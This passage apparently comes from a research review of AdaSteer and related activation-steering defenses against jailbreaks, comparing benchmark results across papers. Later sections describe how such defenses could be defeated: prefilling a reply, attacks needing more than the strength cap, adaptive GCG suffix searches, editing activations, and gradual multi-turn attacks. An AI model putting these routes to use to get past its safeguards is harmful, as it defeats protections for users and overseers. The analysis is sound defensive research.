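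These ablations support the claim that the model needs a counter-push on harmless prompts. They don't support Zhao and colleagues' broader conclusion that steering along both directions is necessary, because a counter-push along the rejection direction works about as well, with a slightly lower win rate on all three models. None of the ablations tests whether *measuring* harmfulness separately is necessary, because none removes the harmfulness reading from the calculation of the coefficients.

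### Is the varying strength responsible?

Zhao and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would keep AdaSteer's vectors and layers but give every prompt the same λ_r and λ_c. The methods they compare it with differ from AdaSteer in several ways at once. Jailbreak Antidote, for example, uses a different direction, discards most of that direction's components, and steers only the last token, whereas AdaSteer steers every token. Any of these differences could explain why AdaSteer does better.

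The results still give decent indirect evidence that adaptation matters. On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer made the model refuse more jailbreaks and fewer harmless questions. Steering with a constant strength along one refusal direction would probably move both refusal rates the same way. Some part of the method must therefore treat the two kinds of prompt differently, and only the coefficients depend on the prompt.

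*ALTSTEER* (2026), a later steering paper, groups AdaSteer with CAST as methods that steer selectively. Comparing AdaSteer with a switch that uses the same vectors would help show whether the strength needs to vary *continuously*. On Llama, a well-placed switch might do nearly as well, because λ_r is at one of its two limits for most positions.

CAST is a poor substitute for that switch. It barely raised DSR on Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that CAST distinguishes plain harmful prompts from benign ones, while jailbreaks imitate benign prompts. This is plausible, but according to the CAST paper, the method is highly sensitive to its settings. Zhao and colleagues do not describe how they chose the settings for any rival in the main comparison, whereas they tuned AdaSteer with a grid search on a validation set that included jailbreak templates.

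To check whether different settings would help the two rivals they considered most advanced, the researchers varied the settings of Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical on Llama and plotted DSR against CR and against win rate. For both methods, gains in safety came with losses elsewhere. Shen and colleagues had already found that increasing Jailbreak Antidote's strength on this model raised DSR but lowered the win rate.

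Zhao and colleagues add that AdaSteer "remains unaffected" by this trade-off. But they describe varying only the other methods' settings, and results from a single configuration can't show a trade-off. AdaSteer has settings that could produce one, including two slopes, two intercepts and four bounds. For instance, raising the lower bound on λ_r should stop more jailbreaks but cause more refusals of harmless prompts. A fairer test would vary AdaSteer's settings too and compare the methods at equal CR.

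The sweep makes it less likely that AdaSteer won on Llama only because the team tuned its rivals badly. The team did no such check on Gemma, where Jailbreak Antidote raised DSR by just 11 points. Shen and colleagues got a 24-point gain with Jailbreak Antidote in their own tests on Gemma, though they used other attacks.

### Larger models and running cost

Zhao and colleagues also tried AdaSteer on two other sizes of Qwen2.5:

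| Model | DSR | CR | Win rate with AdaSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.86 → 80.29 | 94.75 → 94.05 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43 → 91.71 | 95.00 → 91.10 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.57 → 93.71 | 97.50 → 97.15 | 47.9 |

The increase in over-refusal on the 7B model does not seem to be a general problem with Qwen, since the other two Qwen models lost less than a point of CR. The 3B model remained fairly weak against two attacks, refusing 56% of the enciphered requests and 48% of those disguised as editing tasks. The paper lists steering settings only for the 7B model, so it is hard to tell how much retuning the other sizes needed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested models with 30 billion parameters or more.

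The researchers compared each method's total inference time with that of the undefended model, using batches of 64 prompts where the method allowed it. Their plot shows AdaSteer among the methods with high DSR and low running time, but the text gives no figures for the overhead. The comparison is also hard to interpret for methods that cannot process prompts in batches. If the researchers timed those methods one prompt at a time against an undefended model running in batches, much of the apparent slowdown would come from the lack of batching, which better software might fix.

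## Do the results hold outside the authors' own tests?

The most useful outside test of AdaSteer comes from Canesse and colleagues, based mainly at École Polytechnique in France. They rebuilt the method for their benchmark, PatchBench, and compared it with AlphaSteer, CAST and an always-on refusal vector. AdaSteer again made models refuse harmful requests far more often. But it also made every model refuse harmless requests more often, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, two of the three models became more willing to answer them.

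### Testing around known failures

PatchBench contains only prompts that a particular model has answered, whereas many jailbreak benchmarks include some that the model already refuses. Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 public prompts through eight open models and used a classifier, WildGuard, to find unsafe answers that did what the prompt asked. They ranked these by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand, and kept 50.

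Another language model then wrote 29 neighbors for each of these failures. Nineteen are harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original request but replace its aim, and five reuse its alarming words in innocent questions. A precise defense should refuse the original and its harmful neighbors but answer the harmless ones. WildGuard was used to classify responses as refusals or not, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human judges on 92.6% of a sample of 202 responses.

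Canesse and colleagues also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The table gives the scores as percentages, first without steering and then with AdaSteer.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 87.9 | 98.6 → 84.4 | 66.5 → 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 → 77.2 | 99.2 → 96.0 | 62.0 → 50.2 |
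| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 → 88.5 | 97.1 → 65.3 | 68.3 → 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 87.6 | 98.8 → 86.7 | 58.4 → 54.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 → 73.6 | 98.6 → 84.2 | not reported |

Llama-3.1-8B is the only one of these models that Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests. There, AdaSteer raised its compliance with harmless questions to almost 98%. On PatchBench, the same model with AdaSteer complied with only about two-thirds of the harmless neighbors. Much of the drop probably comes from PatchBench being a harder test, because AlphaSteer and CAST also did badly on it, with compliance of 73.8% and 70.8%. AdaSteer's compliance was 70.4% when GPT-4o wrote the neighbors instead of Mistral Large, so the choice of writer explains only a little of the drop.

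Mistral, by contrast, still answered nearly all the harmless neighbors with AdaSteer, but it lost 12 points on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues measured general quality only by AlpacaEval win rate, so they could have missed such a loss.

### Comparison with the other methods

These are the averages over the four smaller models:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
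| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |
| Always-on vector | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, AdaSteer and the always-on vector refused nearly the same share of harmful prompts, but AdaSteer answered more of the harmless ones, by 17.5 percentage points on Llama and 58.3 on Gemma. This is better evidence for adapting the strength than anything in the original paper. The two methods also use different vectors, though, so adapting the strength may not account for the whole gain.

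AdaSteer and AlphaSteer are harder to rank. On Qwen, AlphaSteer did better on both measures. On Gemma, AdaSteer's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 22 percentage points higher than AlphaSteer's, but its answer rate on harmless prompts was 8 points lower. On Mistral, AdaSteer was 4 points ahead on harmful prompts with one set of neighbors and 7 points behind with the other.

The ranking of the methods changes again on Llama-4-Scout. With AlphaSteer, the model refused the largest share of harmful prompts (79.7%) and answered the smallest share of harmless ones (74.8%). With the always-on vector, whose effect was much milder than on the smaller models, it refused 62.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.5% of the harmless ones. AdaSteer fell between the two on both measures.

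### How Canesse and colleagues tuned AdaSteer

Their version used 300 harmful prompts that the model had answered and 1,200 that it had refused, while Zhao and colleagues had used between 5 and 15 of each. They also steered only some layers, applying the refusal push from the middle layers and the compliance push in the last quarter.

They chose the settings on held-out prompts of the same kinds as those in the final test: known failures, harmful rewordings and the two types of harmless neighbor. The comparison is fair because all four methods were tuned this way, but a defense in use would face a harder test. PatchBench also does little to test exotic attacks, such as ciphers or optimized suffixes. The two failures printed in the paper are undisguised, direct questions, and the harmful neighbors are rewordings.

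The settings that Canesse and colleagues published don't seem to fit their formula. For Llama-3.1-8B, they list w_r as −0.00063 and b_r as 106.3. If positions are about as large as in the original paper, the formula gives a prompt at −70 a λ_r of about 106, which is hundreds of times the original cap of 0.22 and would barely change with the prompt's position. But if b_r is the position at which the strength reaches zero, so that λ_r = w_r(pos_RD − b_r), the same prompt gets a sensible 0.11. The code probably uses this second formula, because a nearly constant strength would be unlikely to separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as AdaSteer did on Gemma.

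### AlphaSteer learns the reading itself

AlphaSteer is a close relative of AdaSteer, and Weixiang Zhao is a co-author of both papers. Sheng and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, replace the fixed steering vector with a learned matrix Δ at each steered layer:

h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be close to zero when h comes from a benign prompt, and close to the refusal vector r when it comes from a harmful one. They get there in two steps:

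1. They collect activations from about 14,000 benign prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. In practice, they keep the 60% of directions where the benign activations are weakest. Projecting an activation onto these directions removes nearly all of it if the prompt is benign.
2. They take about 2,000 harmful prompts, apply the same projection, and use least squares to find the matrix that best maps what is left onto r.

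Suppose activations have two dimensions, benign ones all lie along the first axis, and a typical harmful one is (1, 2). The projection sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. A benign activation of (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and gets no steering, while the harmful one becomes (0, 2), which the matrix maps to r. An activation of (3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4) and gets a fifth of r.

The matrix is simpler than it looks. Since the target is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, the least-squares solution always has the form Δ = r qᵀ, where q is a single vector. The steering formula then becomes

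h′ = h + λ(q · h) r

AlphaSteer also steers along one refusal vector at each layer and sets its strength with a linear function of the activation. To get that function, AdaSteer uses two difference-in-means directions and two fitted lines, whereas AlphaSteer learns the direction q from thousands of prompts, under the constraint that the function should be zero for benign activations.

AlphaSteer needs a lot of benign data. When it used 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 58% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 91.2%. AdaSteer needs far fewer prompts, which is its main practical advantage over AlphaSteer.

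### Why the two papers' scores don't compare

Sheng and colleagues report average defense success rates for AlphaSteer of 91.93% on Llama-3.1-8B, 97.29% on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.20% on Gemma-2-9B. Set beside AdaSteer's own averages of roughly 92%, 92% and 86%, these figures make it tempting to conclude that AlphaSteer is as good on Llama and better on the other two. However, Sheng and colleagues cite AdaSteer without including it in their main comparison, and the two papers disagree widely even about the methods that both of them tested:

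| Model and defense | DSR in Zhao and colleagues | DSR in Sheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, none | 38.14 | 48.00 |
| Qwen, none | 41.43 | 20.57 |
| Gemma, none | 30.29 | 24.69 |
| Qwen, Surgical | 40.00 | 80.31 |
| Gemma, Surgical | 79.00 | 42.06 |
| Gemma, CAST | 34.14 | 72.97 |

On Gemma, Surgical beats CAST by 45 points in one paper and loses to it by 31 in the other. These gaps are larger than most of the differences either paper uses to show that its own method is best.

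For one of the seven attacks, Sheng and colleagues used PAIR instead of low-resource languages. That can't explain much of the difference between the two papers' results, because on the six attacks they share, the undefended Qwen model refused 46% of prompts in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 21% in Sheng and colleagues'. On AIM, one of those six, it refused 92% and 25%.

The judging instructions also differ. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only about explicit rejection. Sheng and colleagues had it choose between "reject" and "jailbreak", and told it to count any answer containing instructions for illegal or immoral activities as a jailbreak, even if the answer also included a refusal. A reply that refuses and then helps could pass Zhao and colleagues' test but fail Sheng and colleagues'. This would lower Sheng and colleagues' scores, and their score for AIM on Qwen is lower, but on Llama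 they report more refusals of AIM than Zhao and colleagues do (92% against 57%). Each group also prepared its own attack prompts and set up the rival defenses itself, and any of these choices could affect the results.

Nonsense replies are also a problem, because the judge has only two labels and must assign them one. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, Llama with the always-on vector answers a Base64-encoded request with garbled Base64. This setup has a perfect score on the attack the example comes from, so if the example is from the test set, the judge counted that reply as a refusal.

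PatchBench is much better evidence for comparing AdaSteer with AlphaSteer than the two original papers, because one team ran both methods on the same prompts with the same judge.

### A comparison that reuses the old scores

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to provide another outside test. It compares its own defense with AdaSteer and six other methods on the same three models and seven attacks as the AdaSteer paper. The TERM defense tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing an answer, and uses this to weaken or reverse part of the computation in one layer. Its average DSR is higher than AdaSteer's on all three models.

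But all 21 of AdaSteer's attack scores in this comparison match those in the original paper, as do the attack scores of the other six rivals, so Dang and colleagues almost certainly copied them. However, they give the undefended Llama model a refusal rate of 22% on low-resource languages, which supports the view that the 67% in the AdaSteer paper was a misprint.

The new scores and the copied ones also seem to follow different standards. When Dang and colleagues removed one component of TERM, Llama refused none of the AIM prompts and only 3% of those in low-resource languages, yet it still scored 99% on the cipher attack. The copied score for the undefended model on that attack is zero. The most likely explanation is that their judge counted failed attempts to read the cipher as successful defenses.

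Without the cipher attack, TERM leads AdaSteer by about 3 points on Llama and 6 on Qwen, and the two are level on Gemma. Even these smaller gaps are reliable only if both papers used the same prompts for the remaining attacks and the same judging rules.

### Attacks unlike the tuning data

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on attacks that differed from the role-play templates used for validation, and it did fairly well. It is unclear what happens when a new attack requires stronger steering than the designers allowed for.

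An experiment with AlphaSteer shows how suddenly a defense can fail in this way. Sheng and colleagues tried several steering strengths (λ) on Llama-3.1-8B against attacks they had not used in training. At λ = 0.4, the model refused every prompt from AdvPrompter, which uses a language model to write adversarial suffixes, but it refused only 2% of prompts from a version of FlipAttack, which scrambles the request by reversing text. The refusal rate for FlipAttack rose to 49% at λ = 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default for that model. Somebody who had tuned the strength on AdvPrompter alone could easily have set it too low to stop FlipAttack.

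AdaSteer adjusts its strength for each input, but only up to a cap. On Llama, its average refusal strength for AutoDAN prompts is already at the cap of 0.22. A new attack that took more than this to stop would succeed however accurately AdaSteer measured the prompt's position. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these papers shows that such an attack exists.

### Harm that arrives after the prompt

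AdaSteer sets both coefficients from the last token of the prompt and keeps them for the whole answer. This could make it vulnerable to prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue from there.

An attacker who uses prefilling may not need to disguise the request. A plainly harmful request that the model would normally refuse lies on the refusing side of RD, so AdaSteer pushes it only weakly toward refusal. On Llama, the strength would be the minimum of 0.08, which is usually fine because the model refuses without help. But prefilling takes the model past the point where it would have refused, leaving only AdaSteer's weak push to make it refuse.

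This too is an inference, not a test result. The outcome would depend partly on whether the software treats the prefilled words as part of the prompt. If it does, AdaSteer measures at the end of those words, where Zhao and colleagues never calibrated it. Methods that keep updating during the answer have a better chance of detecting the change. TERM recalculates its strength at every generated token, and AlphaSteer's formula can also be applied to each new activation.

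### Attackers who know about the defense

A fixed set of attack prompts can make a defense look stronger than it is. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the prompts with the defense in mind, ideally by testing them against the defended model.

Sheng and colleagues ran one such test on Llama-3.1-8B, giving GCG full access to the steered model and 200 steps to search for suffixes. With the always-on vector, the model had refused every GCG prompt in the fixed set, but its DSR was 79.5% against the adaptive search. With AlphaSteer, DSR fell from 97% to 95.5%. This is encouraging for AlphaSteer, but the search was not very strong, since the undefended model refused 57.5% of the resulting prompts. A longer search, or one aimed at how AlphaSteer reads the activations, might succeed more often.

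Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Canesse and colleagues report a comparable test of AdaSteer. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on their own method to future work. AdaSteer might hold up about as well as AlphaSteer, but its decision depends on only two measurements, which gives an attacker a fairly simple target. On Llama, AdaSteer already applies its weakest push toward refusal to GCG prompts, though no one designed them to have that effect.

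An attacker who can change the model's activations directly can cancel the steering or switch it off. This is true of every defense that steers activations. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent it by withholding access to the model's internals, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't.

### Larger models, reasoning and long tasks

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models with 30 billion parameters or more. The result on Llama-4-Scout partly fills this gap, since that model has 109 billion parameters, though it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. AdaSteer raised the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 56 percentage points, but the final rate of 73.6% was the lowest among the five models in PatchBench.

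Zhao and colleagues also list AdaSteer's reliance on linear steering as a limitation and suggest that nonlinear versions might improve it. The one relevant experiment here is discouraging. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear map with a small neural network, average DSR on Llama rose by 1.5 points, but compliance on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 63.6%. They suspect the network overfitted its training data.

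Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Canesse and colleagues report tests of AdaSteer on reasoning models, agents or conversations with several turns. Sheng and colleagues also list reasoning models as an open question for AlphaSteer. These settings could be difficult for AdaSteer because the model reads or writes much of the text after AdaSteer takes its measurement. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, all under coefficients chosen at the start. An agent reads web pages and files as it works, and any of them could contain harmful instructions. Software could take a new measurement whenever the agent reads one, but the calibration used short, single requests, and the last token of a long web page may give a very different reading.

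Conversations raise a similar problem. AdaSteer could measure each new message, but in a gradual attack such as Crescendo, every message can look like a small and reasonable next step, so AdaSteer may never steer strongly.
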